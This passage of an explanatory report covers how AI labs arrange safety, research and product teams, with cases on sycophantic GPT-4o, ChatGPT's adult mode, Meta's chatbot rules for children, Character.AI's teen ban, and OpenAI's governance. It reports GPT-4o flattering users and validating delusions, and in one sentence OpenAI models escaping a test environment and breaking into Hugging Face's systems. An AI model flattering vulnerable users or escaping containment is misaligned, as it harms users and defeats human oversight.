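Separating safety staff from product teams is most harmful when products change quickly. Simo told Wired that "every week new behaviors emerge with features that we launch" (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*). Safety staff in another part of the company may not hear of a feature until it is nearly finished, when asking for a change means delaying a launch others have already planned.

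A product division may also bring in new methods along with new staff. In September 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, which sells software for A/B tests, for $1.1 billion. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, who had spent about a decade at Facebook, became chief technology officer of Applications under Simo. A company can use good testing tools to detect harm as easily as growth. It could, for example, measure whether a reminder to take a break helps people stop. The company still chooses which result to prioritize, but the tools make it much easier to try hundreds of small changes and keep whatever improves the metric it chose.

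The applications division can't explain the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI released the update about two weeks before it announced the division.

### Simo's record and her critics

Simo worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2021 and ran its main app for the last two and a half years. She told Wired that the company had not done well at "anticipating the risks that our products would create in society". She said the risks at OpenAI were "very real", but that the company had the culture and priorities to deal with them from the start. Paoli reports that mental health was one of her first initiatives, along with a programme to certify workers' AI skills. She oversaw the launch of parental controls for teenagers' accounts, and OpenAI was working on software to estimate users' ages. She said that with 800 million weekly users, doing the right thing every time was "exceptionally hard", so the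 company tried to catch as much bad behaviour as it could and then refine its models.

She attributes Facebook's problems to a failure to foresee harm. Critics of social media say Facebook often knew about harm and kept the features that caused it because they raised engagement. Documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021 include internal warnings that a 2018 change to the news feed had rewarded angry posts. If the critics are right, better forecasting is not enough, because a company that foresees a harm still has to give up some growth to prevent it.

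Simo's part in this is hard to establish. She took over the Facebook app in 2019, after the change to the feed, though she was in charge during some of the later internal debate. Before that she had worked on mobile advertising and led video products. In 2016, while she was leading video products, Facebook admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos, because its calculation left out views shorter than three seconds. Advertisers sued, and the company later settled for $40 million. The episode shows that a company that sells attention can use an inflated measure of it for years, but it isn't evidence that Simo knew the number was wrong.

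Simo led Instacart from 2021 to 2025, building up an advertising business and taking the company public. In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, whose software tests prices. In December 2025, a study by Consumer Reports and two campaign groups found that Instacart was showing different customers different prices for the same groceries, in some cases 23% apart. The company said that retailers set the prices and that the tests did not use personal data. It then ended the tests. The same month, it agreed to pay $60 million to settle a federal complaint about its "free delivery" offers and other practices, while denying wrongdoing. Critics see a pattern of experimenting on customers without their knowledge. Simo's defenders can reply that price tests and advertising are ordinary in retail, and that she had left before the study appeared.

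Her record at OpenAI is similarly mixed. During her months in charge, the company introduced parental controls, launched advertising, closed Sora, and argued internally over an adult mode for ChatGPT. Someone who expected an executive from Facebook to pursue growth could cite the advertising, but the parental controls are consistent with her account of Facebook's mistakes.

### The reorganisation of 2026

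Simo went on medical leave in April 2026, and Brockman took over products temporarily. By then her title had changed from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI Deployment. On 15 May OpenAI officially put Brockman in charge of products, in addition to his work on computing infrastructure, according to the Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). The company still expected Simo to return, and said she had worked with Brockman on the changes.

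Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* reported that Brockman divided products into four areas. Thibault Sottiaux took the core product and the developer platform, Nick Turley took business customers, Ashley Alexander took consumers, and Raji took infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. Putting advertising and data science under one executive matters for the promise that advertising doesn't affect ChatGPT's answers. In many technology companies, data scientists help design A/B tests and interpret the results. If they do so at OpenAI, the executive responsible for ad revenue also oversees the people who report whether ads are changing how users behave.

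On 9 July Simo announced that she would step down and stay on as a part-time adviser. Her chronic illness, which affects heart rate and blood flow, had become much worse, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*. OpenAI did not plan to replace her. Her duties went to Brockman, Sarah Friar and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to reports summarised in PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026).

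The next day, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too. OpenAI had just put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, as vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, who reported to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Altman, the chief executive, had promised in a memo the year before that Safety Systems would report directly to him, but there were now two executives between him and the department.

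The two departures came a day apart, but nothing published connects them. Simo gave a medical reason. The accounts of Heidecke's exit don't give a reason, and leaving after a reorganisation doesn't show that he objected to it. Jan Leike did explain why he resigned as head of alignment in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). That is direct testimony about priorities, but it dates from a year before the applications division existed.

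Chen gave two reasons for merging safety into research. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate, and he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) notes critics' response that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. The merger was OpenAI's second of this kind in under two years. The company had also disbanded three teams concerned with longer-term safety since 2024, including one it had promised 20% of its computing power. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, from the newsletter aidatumpoint, argues that the reporting line matters more than the number of people who have left, and highlights Chen's remark about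 speed.

Safety researchers can work on the training team or in a separate department, and each arrangement guards against a different failure. The flattering GPT-4o update began with a badly weighted reward signal, and the launch tests didn't catch the problem. A safety researcher who worked on the training might have noticed it weeks earlier, while a separate department checking the finished model might not have. But if a finished model fails a test and the company badly wants to release it, the person who objects needs a boss with no stake in the release date.

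The merger gives Glaese two jobs that, under Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, would be better given to different people. Research has visible results, such as benchmark scores and new models, while good safety work often results in nothing happening. The pressure on safety work now comes as much from research progress as from user growth. The merger can still work if progress on one task helps the other, as when a technique for making a model follow instructions also makes it safer.

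In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. So a company with safety work inside its research division can still hold back a finished model. One case can't show whether OpenAI does this more or less often than it would have under the old arrangement, and the company has not published a record of the launches its safety staff opposed.

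Power continued to consolidate under Brockman, as The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* describes. In August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. By the end of that month he ran almost the whole commercial operation as well as products, and answered only to Altman, according to Parekh (2026), an analyst summarising The Verge's reporting in *AI*.

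In the latest arrangement that published accounts describe, Brockman runs products, advertising, sales and computing infrastructure, and Chen runs research and safety. OpenAI no longer has a separate CEO for applications, but it still separates the people who sell models from the people who study them. Brockman now also has a say over computing power, which research and products both need. He told Stratechery that with consumers and businesses, "we don't want to do two things, we want to do one thing", meaning a single system for personal life and work. He said OpenAI closed Sora because it needed to focus. A leader with this much authority can close a distracting product quickly, but can also settle a dispute over computing power in favour of a profitable product.

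### Reporting lines at other labs

Unlike OpenAI, Google brought research and its consumer chatbot together. In October 2024 it moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, putting Demis Hassabis in charge of both. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would improve feedback between the teams and bring new models to the app faster. That feedback can also teach a model to flatter users if researchers take their approval too literally. After the move, Google still had to decide how to balance speed and caution. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model's safety report, explaining that the release was experimental.

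Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and put its AI research and AI product teams under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Instagram, WhatsApp and the advertising business stayed outside the lab. Conversations with the lab's assistant help another part of Meta choose ads, so the advertising business can benefit even if Wang has no advertising target.

Microsoft created a consumer division, Microsoft AI, in March 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. It ran the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, while most of the underlying models came from OpenAI, a separate company. In October 2025 Suleyman said Microsoft would not offer simulated erotica. In March 2026 Microsoft moved the consumer and business versions of Copilot under one product executive and left Suleyman to concentrate on building models.

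Anthropic has a product organisation alongside its research teams, which makes its structure the closest match to OpenAI's in 2025. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, became its chief product officer in May 2024. In January 2026 he moved to a group that builds experimental products, and Ami Vora, who had worked at Facebook and WhatsApp, took over the product organisation. Anthropic also combines safety with research in its senior leadership. In October 2024 it made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responsible for its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, he and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough.

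| Company | Where the consumer assistant sat | A choice the company made |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate division from 2025, under Brockman from 2026 | Put ads in ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Product organisation beside research | Ruled out ads in Claude |
| Google | Inside the research lab from 2024 | Had no plans for ads in the Gemini app in January 2026 |
| Meta | Under the same chief as research from 2025 | Uses conversations to select ads |
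| Microsoft | Separate from the lab that supplied most of its models | Refused to offer erotica |

A lab's organisational structure does not predict its advertising policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both had separate product organisations led by former Facebook or Instagram executives, yet they chose opposite policies. Google and Meta each put research and the assistant under one person, but Meta used people's conversations to target ads while Google kept ads out of its app. The source of a company's revenue fits the pattern somewhat better. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, OpenAI has around a billion free users to pay for, and Google can wait to add ads because its search engine already makes a profit. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of revenue from that of leaders, history or law. Revenue also doesn't explain everything, since Google and Meta both depend on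 advertising but made different choices.

OpenAI provides another comparison, because its structure and leaders changed while its business stayed the same. Simo, the executive with the strongest background in advertising, had been on leave since April, yet ChatGPT's advertising business grew many times over by December. Much of that growth would have come from her earlier decisions, so it doesn't show that she made no difference. But OpenAI still needed revenue after both she and her division were gone.

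Reporting lines determine who hears about a problem early and whose approval a team needs. They probably have more influence on smaller decisions, such as how many days a tester gets with a new model or whether anyone checks a notification before it goes out. Outsiders rarely see these decisions unless a company publishes an account of a failure, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, and even that account did not name who approved the launch.

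## What happened when growth plans met safety objections?

Reporters and courts have uncovered four decisions in enough detail to show who objected and how the company responded. Two were at OpenAI, one at Meta and one at Character.AI.

### GPT-5, "Code Orange" and "code red"

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, it went back to a March version that also flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding over earlier versions. The March version remained the default model until August.

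In March, Altman received puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not searching conversations for signs of distress. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. These cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they gave OpenAI a strong reason to investigate.

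GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on the day it released GPT-5. This time the objections came from users, who complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers.

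In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's internal chat system described the message to the Times. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Turley had helped bring this focus on usage to OpenAI. He recalled that when he began tracking usage in early 2023, colleagues asked, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?"

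The 5% target left the method open, and staff might have reached it with faster replies or better search. The target is more worrying given Turley's complaint about the safer model, because one obvious remedy was to make ChatGPT warmer again. OpenAI did so that month. Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could now pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

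People still dispute whether this sacrificed safety for growth. OpenAI had some evidence for Altman's claim, including the fall in unsatisfactory replies that it reported later in October. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its trial of ChatGPT also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises. But GPT-5 still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots, the problem a friendlier personality seems most likely to worsen. No published account describes a safety team opposing the new personalities, so it is unclear whether anyone had to overrule one.

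On 2 December Altman declared a "code red", which put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. He postponed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Competition for users therefore delayed the ads that critics feared, though only by weeks. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also asked in his memo for better use of "user signals", which include the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o flatter people.

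ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users in October to 900 million in late February. OpenAI has not published the daily figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached the 5% target or whether the personalities helped.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite more protests. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because free users could no longer choose the model. If one in twelve users paid, 0.1% of all users would be a little over 1% of subscribers.

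### Adult mode

In the same October post, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI's staff had argued about such conversations before the company had its own chatbot. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues thought that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

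In 2025, Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". The company had just formed a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing. It had already announced its erotica feature when it said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users.

The council heard about the plans in January 2026 and unanimously opposed them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Sherwood News, also drawing on the Journal, described the members as "furious". They warned that people could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reported that OpenAI had told the council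 it would go ahead despite the members' concerns.

The council had reason to worry about minors. The software OpenAI planned to use to estimate users' ages at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, so that error rate would have let in up to 12 million of them.

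The 12% is a share of minors, not of the people the software would have admitted. If ChatGPT also had 800 million adult users and the software recognised them all, minors would have made up about 1.5% of those it classed as adults. Both percentages describe the same number of children. The 12% is also a rate for minors in general, and teenagers who were trying to pass as adults might have fooled the software more often.

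OpenAI could have caught more minors by making the software stricter, but it would also have wrongly flagged more adults. Suppose a stricter setting cut the share of minors missed from 12% to 4% but raised the share of adults wrongly flagged from 5% to 15%. It would keep out another 8 million minors, but another 80 million adults would have to prove their age or go without the feature. A company that wants adults to enjoy a feature has a reason to choose the looser setting.

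The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the age-check error rate at roughly one user in ten. If that rate covers all users, it doesn't measure how often minors are mistaken for adults, since many of the errors could be adults mistaken for minors.

The Next Web also reports that engineers found it hard to make OpenAI's models produce sexual content reliably, after OpenAI had trained them to avoid it. When the engineers trained the models on data that included sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out.

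In January, during the dispute over adult mode, OpenAI dismissed a senior critic of the plan, Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence because a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechSpot. The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Nothing published settles which account is right. The council met that same month, but the timing alone can't show a link between her dismissal and her opposition.

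OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on other products. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely and had discussed dropping it altogether. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, which was close to what its council had worried about two months earlier.

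By that time, some employees doubted that adult mode served OpenAI's mission, and some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". That week, in a financial document for investors, OpenAI listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive, which is plausible, but no account identifies who made the decision or explains why. OpenAI closed Sora the same week to concentrate on coding and business products, so it might have dropped adult mode then even if the council had approved.

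### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but forbade it to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, so the product team had not bypassed the people meant to check its work.

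Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Records from New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against Meta, made public in January 2026, show that safety staff had objected to related plans two years earlier. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed.

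The records also include a summary of a February 2024 meeting, which says that Mark Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and wanted adults to be able to have racier conversations. In a message from March, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers of Meta's AI products had refused and said this was Zuckerberg's decision.

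Meta accused New Mexico of choosing documents selectively, and some of the records support its defence. They suggest Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. He therefore seems to have agreed with Sinha on one point while rejecting the parental control. Most of this evidence comes from other people's notes about his views. The records don't show that he had seen or approved the passages Reuters found.

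Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October it announced that parents would be able to turn off private chats with AI characters, a control much like the one its managers had refused in 2024. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. Meta has not said how much usage it lost.

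### What Character.AI's ban cost

Character.AI ended open-ended chat, its younger users' favourite activity, for under-18s in November 2025. Parents had been demanding changes for more than a year. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming obsessed with one of the characters, sued the company in October 2024. The company first responded with smaller measures, including a tool for parents, limits on romantic conversation and notices about time spent.

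Chief executive Karandeep Anand told TechCrunch that those measures had already driven away much of the under-18 audience, according to the TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana as *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He expected the ban to be just as unpopular and to drive away more of these users. *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*, a Verge article copied by techyes, reports that users spent much less time on the features left to teenagers than on chat.

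A sudden ban could also do harm. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might hurt themselves when they lost their companions, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, and it phased the chats out. No one has published figures on how the teenagers fared.

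The company has never said what the ban cost, but a rough estimate is possible. About 10% of its 20 million monthly users were under 18, and it expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of $50 million, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. That is about $4.2 million a month. Bot Mutiny, relaying 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration to the bankruptcy court, puts spending on computing power at $10 million a month in 2025. If minors paid and chatted as much as everyone else, the monthly figures would be:

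| | All users | Under-18s, at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.2 million | $0.4 million |
| Computing costs | $10 million | $1 million |

On these assumptions, the ban would have saved the company about $600,000 a month, because the average user cost more to serve than they brought in. The ban would have lost the company money only if minors had supplied more than about a quarter of the revenue. If teenagers chatted more than adults and paid less, which seems likely, the saving would have been larger.

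The estimate leaves out some expenses and losses. Character.AI had to pay for age checks, which included face scans and identity documents for people whose age the software couldn't determine, and some adults may have left to avoid them. It also lost teenagers who might have subscribed later. And a company trying to raise money or find a buyer needs a growing audience, even an unprofitable one. The 10% share was what remained after the earlier protections, so it understates how many users the company lost to safety measures over two years.

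Still, the ban can't explain much of the bankruptcy. In August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Even if the ban had eliminated all revenue from minors and saved nothing on computing, the estimated $0.4 million a month would have been about a twentieth of that loss. The company's spending on computing power fell to about $7 million a month in 2026. The chief executive credited cheaper chips and open models, and the filings don't show whether having fewer teenage users also contributed.

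The size of the audience also shows no clear drop after the ban. In October 2026 state attorneys general still put it at more than 20 million monthly users, the same as before the ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), though they may have been repeating an old figure.

The ban did not satisfy the company's legal opponents either. The Kentucky Attorney General accused Character.AI of designing characters to attract children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and pointed out that the ban covered only open-ended chat. In their notice to the bankruptcy court, the states listed child safety and age checks among the problems any sale would have to address.

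### Which objections changed the outcome?

The companies responded to different people at very different speeds.

| Decision | Who objected | When the company changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Removing GPT-4o | Users | Within days |
| Adult mode | Advisers, staff and investors | Two months after the council's objection |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Safety staff, then reporters | About 18 months after staff objected, but soon after Reuters asked |
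| Teenagers' chats on Character.AI | Families and regulators | About a year after Garcia sued |

The companies responded fastest to customers, who wanted the less safe product. Response speed didn't depend only on how concerned the companies were, since OpenAI could restore GPT-4o with little effort, whereas Character.AI had to give up part of its audience. But paying users can cancel at once, and a company that follows daily figures will see those cancellations in them, though not a safety adviser's disapproval.

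Advisers and staff had the best information but the least effect on their own. OpenAI's council could not block adult mode, and the company had decided to proceed before it heard the council's vote. At Meta, safety staff lost the argument over parental controls to more senior people. These objections mattered later, once people outside the companies could use them. The council's warning reached the press and helped make adult mode an embarrassment, and the 2024 emails became evidence in New Mexico's case.

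Publicity has the clearest effect of any pressure in these cases, because Meta said it removed the passages after a reporter's questions. Its own reviewers had approved those rules. Legal risk is harder to separate from publicity, since a lawsuit brings both. Character.AI faced suits and regulators for a year and tried milder measures before the ban, which suggests that the pressure had to build. Investors do not always push for growth. Some of OpenAI's pushed against adult mode, which offered little revenue and a lot of risk, though they might have judged it differently if it had promised billions.

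Technical failures helped OpenAI's critics by giving them more time. If the age software and the models had worked properly, the company might have launched adult mode in December, before its council had even heard the plans. Because of the delay, an objection about emotional dependence never had to succeed on its own merits.

These four disputes are a poor sample of what happens inside AI companies, because each became public through a leak, a lawsuit or a visible change to a product. Nobody outside hears about it when a safety team talks a product manager out of an idea, or when the team gives way and no one gets hurt or the harm is too diffuse to trace. The argument over Replika, which ended with OpenAI adopting the stricter rule, took place in 2020 and 2021, but the Times described it only in 2025, after former employees had talked. Safety staff may therefore win more often than the public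 cases suggest, or lose more often on matters too small to leak.

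## Can a charter or a board resist the pressure to grow?

OpenAI's expert council could only advise against adult mode. A company's directors can forbid a product, but in an ordinary company the shareholders elect them and expect them to make money. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change this by writing a public mission into their charters and letting people who are not investors choose directors.

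### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in the charter. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

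The law doesn't specify how much weight each of these interests should get. A board could approve a feature that makes some users more dependent, on the grounds that the revenue pays for safety research, or it could reject the feature, and it would have done its duty either way. Delaware also protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to give up profit but rarely requires them to.

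Users can't enforce the duty. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million of shares if that is less (Delaware Code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, 2023).

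At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking from investors, a 2% stake would be worth $25 billion, so only a handful of owners could sue. Anthropic is already listed, so about 22,500 of its shares would have been enough at the closing price on 20 November. But a shareholder who sues is more likely to complain that the company earned too little than that it kept users talking too long.

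### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but gave up that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

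The attorneys general attached conditions to their agreement. The most detailed text is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. It has five main provisions on control:

- The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that would vote on directors.
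- On "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

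Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and points out that the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

Kolter was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. A federal jury ruled against Musk, a co-founder and early donor, on 18 May, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The outcome leaves enforcement mostly to the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's non-profit, who are "all of humanity". California's attorney general can take a dispute over the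 memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

The Foundation is less independent of the company than its powers suggest, because almost all its directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI agreed that by late October 2026 at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the Foundation's board. By September it had not named one, and the two directors it added in July served on both boards. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff to oversee the company.

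In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The committee is overseeing OpenAI's investigation, but outsiders don't know what the committee had heard about the warning signs in May and June. The committee exists to prevent this kind of danger, and it would probably hear less about a change to ChatGPT's personality.

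### Does "safety" include dependence, advertising and teenagers?

OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security issues" or the contract that gives the committee its approval right. According to the memorandum, the committee oversees safety "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. It can act even if OpenAI's thresholds permit a release, so "safety and security issues" must include more than catastrophic risk.

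Emotional dependence fits that wording fairly well. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, so it is hard to argue that the subject is unrelated to safety. If a new model did badly on the test, the committee could ask for changes or stop the release. However, no public document confirms that the committee has considered the subject.

In a separate paragraph on teenagers, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The paragraph sets no standard for those measures and doesn't put the committee in charge of them. OpenAI could weaken its age checks and still be taking measures of some kind.

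None of the conditions mentions advertising. The committee could plausibly object if ChatGPT showed ads to someone in a mental health crisis. But showing more ads or selling a new ad format would ordinarily look like a business decision, which the company's directors can weigh like any other.

OpenAI has a financial reason to define safety narrowly. Once its directors accept that a feature raises a safety issue, they are not allowed to weigh what it would earn for stockholders, but they can if they call the issue a question of product quality.

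### A feature that raises daily use by 5%

Suppose OpenAI tests a feature in which ChatGPT sends users a warm message every evening asking about their day. Daily use rises by 5%, the increase Nick Turley set as a goal in his 2025 memo, and emotional reliance rises slightly. Even if the share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users with heightened attachment rose only from OpenAI's published 0.15% to 0.16%, that would be another 120,000 people.

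OpenAI has not published who in its product organisation approves such a feature, or whether a feature built on an existing model must pass the emotional reliance test. The table shows how the proposal moves through the bodies outside the product team.

| Body | Does OpenAI have to tell it? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI managers) | No, unless the feature involves a dangerous capability | Recommend safeguards |
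| The company's board | No published rule requires it | Block the feature |
| Safety and Security Committee | No published rule requires it, but Kolter receives whatever the company's board regularly receives | Halt the feature, if it is a safety issue and counts as a "model or AI system" |
| The Foundation's board | No | Replace the company's directors |
| Attorneys general | No | Ask about it at regular meetings, or go to court if OpenAI has broken a condition |
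| Shareholders | No | Sue over the balance of interests, if they hold 2% |
| Users | No | Complain or leave |

Three of these bodies could stop the feature, directly or by replacing directors, but OpenAI may not have to tell any of them about it. Kolter's right to information depends mostly on what the company's board receives. If managers decide a notification is too minor for the board, he may never learn of it. California's attorney general meets senior company staff every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, and could ask about emotional reliance in general. But OpenAI's duty to give California 21 days' notice covers only a few structural changes, such as a change of control or a new mission.

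If Kolter does hear about the feature and persuades the company's directors that it raises a safety issue, they must ignore stockholders' financial interests. But a director could still use OpenAI's flywheel to argue that the company needs the extra revenue for its mission of making AGI benefit humanity. The memorandum doesn't rule out that argument, because it forbids directors to consider stockholders' interests but lets them consider the company's need for money.

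The feature would be harder to launch if it came with a new model, because OpenAI would run its standard safety tests, including the one for emotional reliance, and the committee would have a release to review. Two changes with the same effect on users can therefore get very different scrutiny, depending on whether engineers retrained the model or just added a notification.

### Anthropic's trust

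Anthropic gives control of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue an aim rather than enrich particular people. In October 2026, the trust had one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

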